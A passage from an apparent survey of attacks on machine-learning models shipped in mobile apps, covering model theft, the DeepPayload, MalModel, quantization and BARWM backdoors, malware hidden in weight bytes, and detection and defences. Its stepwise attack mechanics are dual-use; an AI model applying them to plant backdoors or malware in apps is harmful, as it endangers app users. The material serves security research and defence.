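| Model-based | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Distorting answers to suspicious inputs |

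Nayan and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a health app whose developer encrypts the model file, so the attacker tries to copy the model from memory. If isolated hardware prevents that, the attacker turns to side channels, then to the model's answers. They conclude that none of these defences is enough on its own, and find that only app-based attacks work on a large scale. DeMistify, which is not among the attacks they list, complicates that finding because it automated the use of protected models in hundreds of apps.

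The comparison covers 25 attacks. Only 10 had public code, and the researchers could reproduce 8. Two graduate students had up to a week to get each project working. They could reproduce only 2 of the 14 communication-based attacks.

Nayan and colleagues then tried representative attacks on models from the apps they had collected. Besides ModelXRay and ModelXtractor, they tested three attacks that don't start from a copy of the model file. DeepSniffer infers a network's structure from memory traffic. It matched its published results on the original test models but failed on the app models because their log files were incompatible. DeepSteal obtains weights by exploiting a hardware fault in memory chips. They couldn't run it on app models because it supports only four hardware architectures, all outdated.

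ML-Doctor trains a copy of a model from its outputs. It needs models in a PyTorch format, but only 8 of the roughly 3,000 distinct models in the collection were, and none of those 8 loaded. On ML-Doctor's original test data, the attack reached 92% to 94% accuracy.

The results for defences were similar. Two methods that distort a model's answers worked on standard test models and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they produced errors with models from apps. ShadowNet, which protects part of a model in isolated hardware, worked on the networks from its own paper, but preparing each model took so much manual effort that the researchers didn't test it on app models. Ordinary encryption was easier, and a Pixel 6 phone took 0.05 seconds to encrypt a 1 MB file and 0.02 seconds to decrypt it.

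Nayan and colleagues attribute the gap between research and practice largely to software. Researchers mostly build for PyTorch and TensorFlow, but only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow, and app developers increasingly use newer frameworks. An incompatible log file is weak evidence that an app is safe, because a determined attacker might adapt the published tools that failed on these models.

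### What makes theft fail, and whether tuning matters

Huang and colleagues consider model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use custom encryption and custom frameworks. An unknown format is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to open the model, retrain it or compute gradients. It also hampers ModelXtractor, which finds TFLite models in memory by searching for their version label. But a custom format gives little protection against someone who only wants to use the model, as DeMistify's 92% success rate with custom formats shows.

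Encryption was a greater obstacle to DeMistify, but the 45% success rate comes from only 85 apps, which may also have been harder to run for other reasons. Five failures with one supplier's software suggest that unusual code around the model can also stop this kind of reuse.

Most of these methods work the same way whether the developer used feature extraction or fine-tuning. Copying a file or calling an app's own functions does not depend on the values of the weights. Tools that read compiled code recover whatever weights are there, and side channels mainly reveal the network's structure, most of which stays the same when a developer adapts a public network.

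Tuning does affect what the theft is worth. The thief gains only the new classifier if the developer used feature extraction, since the other layers are public, but all the weights may be new if the developer retrained the whole network. Tuning could also affect attacks that train a copy from a model's outputs. Nayan and colleagues note that attackers sometimes start such a copy from a pre-trained model to make it more accurate. This should help most when the target model differs little from the same public model.

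## Adding a backdoor to a finished model: the DeepPayload experiments

To add a backdoor, an attacker has to change an app's model, whereas a thief only has to copy it or make it run. The best-known backdoor methods before 2021 changed the model by training it, which an inference-only file doesn't support. DeepPayload avoids this training by leaving the developer's network unchanged and adding a second, much smaller network beside it.

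### Why earlier backdoors did not suit app models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds a trigger to each copy and gives the copies a false label. The network learns to link the trigger with that label while it learns everything else.

The first trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of a picture of a handwritten digit. The experiment covered 90 versions of the attack, one for each way of passing off one digit as another. In every version, the network gave the false answer for more than 99.9% of the digits with the pixel. Its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for a customer testing it on ordinary pictures to notice.

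In a second experiment, a network for US traffic signs classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign after the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on it. They also adapted a backdoored network to Swedish signs by freezing the earlier layers and retraining the last three on clean pictures. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had partly survived the retraining.

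*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for the original training pictures. Its method, usually called TrojanNN, starts with a finished network and an outline for the trigger, such as the shape of a logo. It picks a well-connected unit and uses gradients to adjust the colours within the outline until that unit responds strongly. It then uses gradients to make substitute training pictures for every label, and retrains the later layers so that a strong response from the unit leads to the attacker's label. On average, the trigger worked on 96.58% of the original test inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 2.35 percentage points.

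Neither BadNets nor TrojanNN suited the models in apps. Both require retraining the victim network, and BadNets also requires control of the training data. TrojanNN computes its own trigger, an irregular pattern of pixels that would be hard to reproduce as an object in front of a phone camera. When Liu and colleagues tried letting the attacker choose any trigger, it worked only 64% of the time on a face recognition network, and accuracy on ordinary faces dropped to 65%.

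Researchers later found ways around the obstacle to retraining. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues converted most of their TFLite models into trainable form, and in 2025, Wei, Fan and colleagues retrained models taken from apps (*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*). But retraining still requires suitable images for each model. An attacker who doesn't have to retrain can prepare one backdoor and insert it into many apps.

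### A second network beside the first

Gu and colleagues had already sketched such a design, in which one network classifies the picture, a separate network detects the trigger, and a final layer chooses between the normal answer and the attacker's. They ruled it out because, in their scenario, the customer specifies the network's structure and would not accept an extra part. An attacker who rewrites the model file in an app doesn't face this restriction, as long as nobody inspects the structure.

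In 2020, Tang, Du and colleagues built an add-on backdoor with only 32 artificial neurons (*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*). It worked every time and didn't reduce the original network's accuracy. However, its trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel pattern in a fixed position, which an attacker can put in a digital file but not in a photo someone else is about to take.

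Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, wanted triggers that were real objects and could appear anywhere in the camera's view. (Yuanchun Li led this work. The 2024 search of AndroZoo was by a different Li.) Their tool first turns the model file into a graph, in which each node is an operation and each link carries data to the next one. It then adds a new path from the input to the output, with three parts:

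- a resizing step, which scales any picture to 160 by 160 pixels
- a trigger detector, a small network that estimates the probability that the trigger is in the picture
- a selector, which passes on either the original network's output or a fixed output that the attacker has chosen.

Finally, the tool converts the graph back into a model file. The app's code needs no changes, because the new model takes the same input and returns output in the same form under the same name.

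In an ordinary program, the selector would be an "if" statement. Neural networks consist of arithmetic operations that run on every input, so Li and colleagues built the choice from multiplication and addition. Let m be 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. If f(x) is the original network's output for picture x, and t is the attacker's output, the altered model returns

$$y = m \cdot t + (1-m) \cdot f(x)$$

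DeepPayload uses the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Suppose the original network scores a picture of a cat as 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog. The attacker wants the scores to be 0.01 for cat and 0.99 for dog.

| Condition | Score for cat | Score for dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (trigger found) | 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.90 = 0.01 | 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.99 | dog |
| m = 0 (no trigger) | 0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 | 0 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | cat |

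The multipliers m and 1−m act as masks. One is always 0 and blocks its option, while the other is 1 and lets its option through unchanged. The attacker trains the detector separately and adds the selector afterwards, so the sudden jump between 0 and 1 doesn't interfere with training, which needs gradients.

The paper is inconsistent about when m becomes 1. In the text, the detector's probability must exceed 0.5, but the formula only requires a number above 0, which practically any probability is. The two conditions would agree if the formula used the detector's raw score, which is normally positive exactly when the probability is above 0.5.

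When m is 0, the user gets the same answer that the developer's network would have given, so the backdoor can reduce accuracy only when the detector reacts to a picture without the trigger. The added path also doesn't depend on the original network's weights, so in principle it works equally well whether the developer used feature extraction, fine-tuned every layer or trained the network from scratch.

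Li and colleagues call this a black-box attack, although the attacker opens the model file and rewrites it. They mean that the attacker doesn't need the training data or any understanding of what the layers do, which is looser than NIST's definition of a black box.

### Training the trigger detector

The detector has to recognise the trigger at different distances, angles and light levels, but few attackers would have thousands of photographs of it. Li and colleagues took five photographs of each trigger and pasted randomly resized, skewed and brightened copies into 13,394 pictures from ImageNet. They used the original pictures as examples without the trigger, and made a third set by pasting in unrelated images so that the detector wouldn't react to just any pasted object. Training took about an hour per trigger.

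The detector has 30,625 weights, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2. At several stages, it keeps only the strongest response to each visual pattern, wherever it occurs in the picture. A small trigger is therefore less likely to get lost than in an ordinary classifier, which summarises the whole picture. The early stages cover patches as small as 7 by 7 pixels and the last covers patches of 91 by 91, so the detector can react to both distant and nearby triggers.

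### How reliably the trigger worked

Li and colleagues tested three triggers: an alert icon shown on a phone screen, a handwritten letter "T" and a face mask. They asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each: four indoor scenes, four outdoor scenes and four portraits. Each set of four included one photograph without a trigger and one with each of the three triggers. The participants made or supplied the triggers themselves.

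| Trigger | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon | 93.5% | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 81.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten "T" | 78.5% | 58.1% | 98.0% |

Recall is the share of photographs containing the trigger in which the detector found it. Precision is the share of the detector's reported triggers that were real. Accuracy is the share of all photographs, with or without the trigger, that the detector classified correctly.

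The detector recognized the easiest trigger, an icon, in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it. This figure, the recall, is a better measure of attack success than the 93.5% success rate reported in the abstract, which is the detector's accuracy over a set of photographs of which about half contained no trigger. The percentages imply that the detector missed the icon in 9 of 84 photographs and raised false alarms on 2 of the 86 without it.

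The detector missed the handwritten letter in more than 40% of photographs, and in more than half of those taken indoors. Its recall for the letter had been 94.1% on the artificially generated pictures, so training it on pasted copies of five photographs evidently didn't prepare it for the handwriting of 30 people. Li and colleagues note that an attacker can make detection more likely by controlling the trigger's size, angle and lighting. They also expect more example photographs to help, although they tested this only for the icon, where using more than ten made little difference.

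For comparison, the DeepPayload researchers trained a MobileNetV2 as a detector on the same generated pictures. It had over 70 times as many weights as their own detector but did worse on real photographs, with a recall of 69.0% for the icon, 46.3% for the mask and 38.4% for the letter.

### The effect on normal use

Li and colleagues added the alert-icon backdoor to five public networks and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, which they attribute to false alarms. The drop could be larger with other triggers. The face-mask detector raised a false alarm on about 12% of the users' photographs that had no mask in them. At that rate, a network that is normally right 65% of the time would lose seven or eight points.

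The backdoor added less than 2 milliseconds to the processing time for each picture, but the researchers measured this on a server. *MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a similar added path to activate malware hidden in a model's weights. On a phone, this added 14 to 16 milliseconds to the 147 that the unaltered MobileNetV2 took, so users would hardly notice either delay.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own version of the handwritten "T" detector, and got much worse results on two of the networks:

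| Network | Accuracy lost, Li and colleagues (icon) | Accuracy lost, Wei and colleagues ("T") | Attack success rate, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.1 points | 5.7 points | 68.4% |
| NASNetMobile | 1.4 points | 7.8 points | 68.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.9 points | 36.7 points | 87.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.9 points | 35.0 points | 87.5% |

(The fifth network in the original test, InceptionV3, lost 1.3 points. Wei and colleagues did not include it.)

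A loss of 36.7 points would make the backdoor obvious to anyone who used the app. Wei and colleagues suggest that the added parts may disrupt feature extraction in ResNet50 and VGG16, which are deeper and more complex. This explanation doesn't fit the design, because the original layers still process the same picture. If the selector worked as described, the detector must have raised false alarms on more than half of the ordinary pictures.

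Preprocessing is a more likely cause. In the standard versions from the Keras software library, MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile take colour values from −1 to 1. ResNet50 and VGG16 take values across a range about a hundred times wider, with the colour channels in a different order. DeepPayload resizes the picture for its detector but doesn't convert the colours, so a detector trained on one format would receive unfamiliar values from a model that uses the other. This would also explain why networks that share a format have almost identical attack success rates in the table.

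Wei and colleagues also tried DeepPayload on 11 image classifiers from real apps. The attack success rate averaged 83.9%, ranging from 63.9% for a banknote classifier to 91.9% for one that identifies plant seedlings. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.2% to 87.9%, and the worst affected model lost 6.6 points. Most of the models in their collection came from MobileNetV1 or MobileNetV2, so the results are weak evidence about other network families. Wei and colleagues don't report how much of each network its developer had retrained. But the detector never uses the developer's weights, so the differences between apps more likely come from the pictures and their preprocessing.

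### What happened in 116 apps

Li and colleagues tested how many real apps would still work with an altered model. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained TensorFlow or TFLite models. An automated process unpacked each of these apps, added the backdoor to its models and repackaged it. Afterwards, 54 of the 116 apps (46.6%) still ran.

The paper describes these 54 as "successfully attacked", but its test was only whether the app could be used normally without crashing. It gives no attack success rate for them and doesn't report how many reacted to a trigger. The laboratory figure of 93.5% therefore can't be applied to the 54 apps. The researchers do show the backdoor working in three:

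- A driving assistant identified a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a "no stopping" sign.
- An app that reads banknotes to people with impaired sight took a 20-euro note with a handwritten trigger for 500 Hungarian forints.
- A simple face authentication app took a person holding a handwritten sign for someone else.

The attack on face authentication takes more preparation than the others. The model turns a face into a row of numbers, which the app compares with those stored for the phone's owner. The attacker first runs a photograph of the owner through a copy of the model and uses the result as the fixed output. The altered app must also be on the owner's phone, and the attacker needs physical access to that phone to show it the trigger.

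Of the 54 apps, 21 had at least 100,000 downloads. One was a payment app with more than 100 million, but the paper doesn't show that altering its model would let anyone steal money. The less popular apps included several demonstrations of machine-learning software and a few medical tools, such as one that screens for diabetic eye disease.

The other 62 apps failed for four reasons:

| Cause | Apps |
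|---|---|
| The app resisted repackaging | 34 |
| DeepPayload could not decode the model | 18 |
| The model did not take ordinary colour pictures | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible type of number | 2 |

An app can resist repackaging by checking its own signature. An attacker who rebuilds the app doesn't have the private key the developer signed it with and has to use a different one, so the app can detect the change and shut down. Li and colleagues found no other effective protection against this attack in the apps they tested.

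The process altered the model before rebuilding the app, so the 34 apps that resisted repackaging presumably contained models that DeepPayload could handle. Together with the 54 that ran, they make up 88 of the 116 apps, or 76%. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach such models in other ways. For example, someone who controls the network connection might replace a model while the app downloads it, or another app on the phone might overwrite a model kept in shared storage. They did not test either method.

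The 18 undecodable models may have used custom formats or an unknown version of a framework. The eight models with unsupported inputs handled data such as speech or text, which would need a different kind of detector. The last two were quantized, so they took pictures as whole numbers instead of the floating-point numbers the detector expected. Li and colleagues believe more programming could fix all these problems, though it would not be enough for a well-encrypted model.

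The DeepPayload researchers did not attribute any failure to how a developer had tuned the model. This is what we would expect from the design, but they didn't record tuning, so their results don't directly compare feature extraction with fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues succeeded with 24 of 58 apps and also listed no failures due to tuning. Both studies started with 43,507 Google Play apps and shared some researchers, so their samples may overlap.

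### Could anyone detect the change?

Li and colleagues submitted the altered apps that still worked to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. None of the programs reported a problem. The researchers had expected this, because antivirus software mostly looks for suspicious code and DeepPayload doesn't change any code. Someone who inspected the model itself might still find the backdoor easily.

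Li and colleagues advise developers to get pre-trained models only from trusted sources, encrypt the model file, have the app check the file's signature before using it, and store and run models in isolated hardware. The signature check would detect DeepPayload's changes because any change to the file invalidates the signature. But the check is part of the app, so an attacker who can rebuild the app may also be able to remove the check.

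One suggested defence is for app reviewers to scan models for unusual structures. DeepPayload should be easy to detect this way, because few image classifiers have a second path that runs directly from the input to the output and ends in a choice between two answers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, found that automated inspection can detect such obvious bypasses quickly, for instance by comparing the finished file with a trusted record of the intended structure. However, it often misses backdoors whose parts are disguised or spread over many layers. For important models, the survey therefore recommends also running the model on many altered inputs and watching for sudden changes in its answers, although this can also fail if the trigger is complex.

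People are poor at finding backdoors without such tools. In a test described in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 reviewers compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process pictures and text. Before they knew about the backdoors, most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning, one reviewer found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the backdoor in the other. The reviewers were reading source code, and an extra path might be easier to see in a diagram of the network from an app's model file.

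Backdoors in a network's structure can also enter earlier, through a public model that developers adapt. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) designed one that survives even complete retraining, because the harmful connection is in the structure, not the weights. DeepPayload would be less durable in a public model. Its selector comes after the final layer, so a developer who replaced that layer to adapt the network would probably discard the selector too.

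Some companies already scan public models for such structures. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security firm Protect AI flagged SoccerTwos, a widely available model file, as containing an architectural backdoor. They treat this and similar findings as suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the hidden paths.

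## Later backdoor experiments that leave the network's structure alone

DeepPayload adds a second path to the network, and anyone who opens the altered file in a model viewer can see it. Wei and colleagues call this visibility a fatal flaw. Researchers have tried four ways to hide an attack in the weights instead, where a viewer shows only millions of unremarkable numbers. Three of these leave the network's structure unchanged. The fourth, MalModel, hides its harmful content in the weights but still needs an added path to activate it.

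### Malware in the last digits of the weights

In the attack Hua and colleagues describe, the attacker hides a malicious Android program in the weights of an existing app's model and distributes the rebuilt app. The model still classifies pictures almost as before. When the trigger appears, the app reassembles the hidden program and runs it. The program can then, for example, send the user's text messages to the attacker.

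A standard weight takes up four bytes. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give the rough size of the number, and the remaining 23 give its exact digits. Overwriting the last two bytes therefore changes the weight very little. In an example from the paper, keeping the first two bytes limits a weight to between 0.03564 and 0.03589, while keeping only the first byte allows anything from 0.03125 to 0.125.

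Hua and colleagues hid seven malware samples, from 0.5 MB to 9.6 MB, in seven public networks. SqueezeNet, a 4.73 MB network, lost only 0.35 percentage points of accuracy with a 2.09 MB sample, but its accuracy fell from 55.2% to less than 1% with a 3.16 MB sample. MobileNet and MobileNetV2 failed in the same way with the largest sample. All three failures happened because the networks were too small for the samples. SqueezeNet has 1.24 million weights, so two bytes from each provide at most 2.48 MB, and a larger sample requires a third byte.

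To measure stealth, the researchers submitted their apps to VirusTotal. Between 22 and 38 antivirus programs recognised each original malware sample, and 7 to 22 still did after ordinary obfuscation. None of the 62 programs flagged the samples hidden in models. The researchers also converted models into greyscale images and ran software that looks for data hidden in pictures. It gave clean and infected models the same score, 0.5, which was higher than its score for any picture that contained malware. Its scores for models are therefore probably meaningless.

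MalModel leaves two other traces because the attacker has to add both code that extracts and starts the program and a path that detects the trigger. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this path is conspicuous.

The path also caused most of the failures in real apps. The attack worked in 24 of 58 apps. In 18 of the other 34, the model had several inputs or outputs, and the automatic tool couldn't tell where to attach the path. Of the remaining models, seven were encrypted or in a custom format, six used unsupported operations, and three processed text or speech. The paper shows the malware running in three apps, including a traffic-sign app, where motion blur in the camera picture triggered it, and a face recognition app, where a pair of glasses did.

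Hua and colleagues add that the method may not suit quantized models. An 8-bit weight is only one byte long, which leaves little room to hide anything.

### A backdoor that appears during conversion

Quantization hinders MalModel but makes another attack possible. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained models in which the trigger has no effect at full precision but works after conversion to 8-bit weights. The attacker is whoever supplies the full-precision model, such as a company hired to train it or a stranger who posts it online. The developer unknowingly activates the backdoor by running a standard converter. The attacker doesn't need to repackage an app or know which apps use the model.

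The attack relies on rounding. To convert a weight w, the software divides it by a constant S, called the scale, and rounds the result to a whole number q:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w / S)$$

When the model runs, q stands for the value S × q. (A second constant can shift the whole numbers up or down, but it is 0 in this example.) With a scale of 0.01, four weights would convert as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Rounded | Value after conversion |
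|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1080 | 10.80 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1120 | 11.20 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1149 | 11.49 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1151 | 11.51 | 12 | 0.12 |

The first two weights differ at full precision but become equal after quantization, while the last two start almost equal and end up a full step apart.

Small differences like these can determine whether a backdoor works. Suppose a trigger covers 36 pixels, each with the value 1, and the backdoor activates when the weighted sum of those pixels exceeds 3.9. If every weight is 0.108, the sum is 3.888 and the backdoor stays inactive. Conversion then changes every weight to 0.11, which raises the sum to 3.96 and activates the backdoor.

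Ma and colleagues trained their models in two steps. They first made an ordinary backdoored model by adding a trigger and a false label to 1% of the training pictures. Converting this model to 8 bits would preserve the backdoor. They then retrained the full-precision model to correctly classify pictures containing the trigger. During retraining, they penalised changes in the rounded weights, let no weight move by more than half a rounding step, and kept each layer's scale fixed. A weight could move from 0.112 to 0.108, for instance, without changing the 8-bit model.

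They had first tried to train for both goals at once, but the goals conflicted and the results fluctuated. Tian and colleagues used the same approach in a separate attack on PyTorch Mobile, another framework for phones. According to Ma and colleagues, that attack's success rate averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 27.8 percentage points.

The two-step method was much more reliable. Ma and colleagues tested it on three networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50), each trained on handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs. At full precision, the attack success rate was at most 1.04%, which the researchers attribute to ordinary mistakes. After conversion with TFLite, it rose to between 98.8% and 100%. On ordinary pictures, the converted models' accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of models without a backdoor.

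The attack also worked with two other TFLite settings and with PyTorch Mobile, all of which used 8-bit weights. Ma and colleagues did not test conversion to 16-bit floating-point numbers, which rounds much more finely.

### Whether detectors find the dormant backdoor

Ma and colleagues measured stealth with four backdoor detectors. One, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change that would make a model assign a given label to any picture, and reports a backdoor if one label needs far less change than the others. It flagged one of the nine full-precision models, but for the wrong labels. After conversion, it flagged four of the nine.

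STRIP, another detector, distorts a picture in many ways and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, as it would if a trigger controlled it. STRIP detected pictures with the trigger only after the model was converted. ABS and MNTD, the other two detectors, missed the backdoor even then. When the researchers changed the trigger in one network to work only on pictures from certain classes, all four detectors missed the backdoor both before and after conversion.

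A developer who checks only the full-precision model will therefore probably find nothing. Ma and colleagues thought few developers would check the converted file, because Neural Cleanse and ABS need gradients or internal values that a .tflite file doesn't readily provide. This is less of an obstacle now that Zhou and colleagues have automated the conversion of such files into models that provide gradients.

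Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the weights before converting them. The noise makes some weights round to a neighbouring whole number, which disabled the backdoor in two test models without noticeably reducing accuracy. But somewhat stronger noise undid the second training step and brought the backdoor back, this time at full precision as well. Google's TFLite team confirmed that changing TFLite wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from post-training quantization in general.

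The experiments used no real apps, and the pictures measured at most 32 by 32 pixels. They also assume that the developer converts the model as received, whereas most app developers adapt a public model first. Ma and colleagues expect retraining to remove the backdoor, but they did not test fine-tuning or feature extraction. Fine-tuning would probably push many weights across a rounding boundary. Feature extraction would leave the copied layers unchanged but replace the final layer, which contains the attacker's chosen label.

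### Retraining a rebuilt copy

BARWM, a method by Wei and colleagues, attacks models in apps that developers have already released. These models are stored in an inference-only format, so the attacker first rebuilds the model in a form that can be trained. To do this, the attacker reads the layers and weights from the file, creates the same network in the Keras training software, and copies the weights into it. After checking that both versions produce the same outputs, the attacker retrains the copy with a backdoor, converts it back, and puts it in the app. The new file has the same structure as the old one.

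BARWM also hides the trigger. DeepPayload's trigger is an object that looks much the same in every picture, so a detector can search for what the suspicious pictures have in common. BARWM instead uses a neural network to hide a fixed piece of text in each picture as a faint pattern that varies with the picture. Wei and colleagues trained this network together with a second one that reads the text back, to keep the text readable and the picture close to the original.

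They collected 38,387 apps from Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. Of these models, 40 classified images, but only 11 came with enough information about their inputs and labels. The attacker needs the labels to collect suitable pictures for retraining. On these 11 models, Wei and colleagues compared BARWM with DeepPayload and with two simpler triggers that they also added by retraining:

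| Attack | Average attack success rate | Average accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.22% |
| DeepPayload, handwritten "T" | 83.88% | 87.90% |
| Retraining, white square | 95.34% | 90.83% |
| Retraining, faint random noise | 95.64% | 90.98% |
| BARWM | 96.38% | 91.15% |

BARWM's success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than DeepPayload's, but a plain white square used as the trigger did almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore comes from retraining, and the hidden pattern mainly makes the trigger harder to see.

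The average loss of accuracy was small, but the change also varied between models. Five of the 11 models became more accurate, probably because retraining used the researchers' own pictures. A pneumonia classifier lost 4.8 points. BARWM lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8.8 points on the public networks MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile, about one point more than DeepPayload did in the same test.

Wei and colleagues measured stealth by comparing pictures with and without the trigger. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when two pictures are more alike. On ImageNet, BARWM scored 26.4 decibels and DeepPayload 19.7. A score of 26.4 corresponds to a typical change of about 12 in colour values that run from 0 to 255. The researchers call this change imperceptible based on example pictures, but they report no test with other viewers. They also did not run any backdoor detectors,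 so their claim that BARWM is harder to detect in the model rests on the model's unchanged structure.

BARWM's hidden pattern is also harder to use than an object such as a handwritten sign, which an attacker can hold in front of someone else's camera, because the pattern has to be computed for each picture. BARWM borrows a technique called StegaStamp, which was designed to survive printing and photographing, but Wei and colleagues tested only digital pictures.

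### Changing weights without training

An attacker could avoid retraining by working out directly which weights to change. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this an adversarial weight attack and notes that earlier versions relied heavily on the victim model's gradients. Its method requires knowing only the victim's architecture. The attacker trains a small network to detect the trigger, then overwrites a narrow part of the victim model with that network's weights. The detector does a similar job to DeepPayload's but occupies existing layers.

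TYPHON applies the idea of changing weights directly to models in apps. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on TYPHON, the attacker makes a writable copy of the model, calculates new values for selected weights, and overwrites the old ones. This can make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor, while its answers to ordinary inputs remain useful. (THEMIS, a tool that marks a model to prove who owns it, changes weights in a similar way.)

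The survey reports no success rates, stealth tests or number of apps for TYPHON, so its description alone doesn't show how well the attack works. According to the survey, the main difficulty is finding the few weights that control the relevant behaviour, among millions that affect one another, without gradients and without spoiling the model's normal answers.

### What the attacker has to know

The methods differ most in how much they demand of the attacker:

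| Method | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | After release | The model's input and output format, and pictures of the trigger | 116 apps |
| MalModel | After release | The same, plus the size and number format of each layer | 58 apps |
| Quantization backdoor | Before conversion | Control of training, the training data and the converter | 9 laboratory models |
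| BARWM | After release | Every layer and weight, the labels, and suitable pictures | 11 models from apps |
| TYPHON | After release | A writable copy of the model, and knowledge of which weights matter | Not stated in the survey |

One DeepPayload detector can serve many models, but BARWM requires a new set of pictures and more training for each model. TYPHON requires a new search for the important weights in each model, although an attacker might be able to reuse part of that search if several developers had used feature extraction on the same public network. None of these studies compares results for feature extraction and fine-tuning to test how much a developer's tuning affects the attacks.

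The unchanged structure protects an attacker only from someone who inspects the file without the original. MalModel, BARWM and TYPHON change the file after release, so comparing its hash with the hash of the developer's copy would reveal the change. This check would not expose the quantization backdoor, because the developer's copy already contains it.

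## The first robustness test on real apps

Huang, Hu and Chen ran what they describe as the first test of adversarial attacks on models from real apps. Unlike the backdoor studies, which altered the models, they altered only the pictures given to them. They presented the work in May 2021 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in the same session as DeepPayload. Their surrogate for each app's model was the public network it was based on.

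### Which models the apps contained

The researchers collected 62,822 apps from Google Play, in categories likely to involve images, such as photography, shopping and social media. Their search tool unpacked each app, looked for file names typical of TFLite models, and ran each file on random data to check that it worked. It found 267 working models in 101 apps. This method misses encrypted models and those with unusual file names.

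Of the 267 models, 182 (68%) were identical copies from Google Mobile Vision, a ready-made framework that detects faces, barcodes and text. The share was higher in Huang and Chen's 2022 collection, at 1,120 of 1,345 models (83%). Most of the TFLite models found in these apps were therefore Google's own files.

Among the other 85 models, the researchers also found seven pairs of identical models in different apps. They suggest that the two developers in each case may have used the same public model, or that one may have copied the other's.

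### Two measures of similarity

To find adapted models, which are similar to a public model but not identical, Huang, Hu and Chen wrote a tool that compares two models layer by layer. It first turns each model into a list with one entry per layer, made up of the layer's name, dimensions and data type. Two entries match only if all three are the same. The tool then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of matching layers that appears in both lists in the same order, even if other layers come in between. If this series has $L_{match}$ layers and the two models have $L_{total}$ layers between them, then

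$$\text{structural similarity} = \frac{2 L_{match}}{L_{total}}$$

If the structural similarity is at least 80%, the tool also compares the weights. It goes through the two models position by position and records whether the layers have exactly the same weights. If the longest unbroken run of identical layers has $N_{true}$ layers, out of $N_{total}$ positions compared, then

$$\text{parametric similarity} = \frac{N_{true}}{N_{total}}$$

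Suppose a public network has ten layers. A developer freezes the first six, retrains the next three and replaces the tenth with a new classifier. Nine layers still match in name, dimensions and data type, so the structural similarity is 2 × 9 / 20, or 90%. Only the first six layers have the same weights, so the parametric similarity is 6/10, or 60%. If the developer had frozen all nine copied layers, both measures would be 90%.

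In a real network, the parametric similarity after feature extraction is closer to 100%, because the new classifier makes up less of the network. Huang and Chen got 98.72% for the MobileNetV2 that TensorFlow's official tutorial adapts.

Both measures can underestimate how closely related two models are. Structural similarity depends on layer names, so a developer who renamed every layer would reduce it to zero without changing how the network works. Parametric similarity counts only the longest run of unchanged layers. If the developer in the example had retrained only layer 5 and replaced layer 10, eight layers would be unchanged, but the longest run would be four layers and the score would be 40%. The measure also treats a tiny change in a layer's weights the same as a complete change.

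In their 2022 study, Huang and Chen replaced the common subsequence with the Levenshtein distance, the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into the other. Their similarity score was the total number of layers in both models minus this distance, divided by the total. They kept the 80% threshold, which is less strict on this scale. For two models of equal length, replacing 40% of the layers gives a score of 80%, compared with 60% under the older measure.

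### How many models came from public ones

Huang, Hu and Chen compared the 85 remaining models with 91 public ones on TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of pre-trained models. They report that 43 of the 85 (50.59%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model.

In the introduction and conclusion, however, they put this share at 61.18%, which would be 52 models. By their count, 52 of the 85 were also structurally similar to another model in their own collection, so they may have confused the two comparisons. The lower figure is more credible because they break the 43 models down by type:

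| Task | Public model | App models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | MobileNetV1 or V2 | 21 |
| Image classification | InceptionV3 | 2 |
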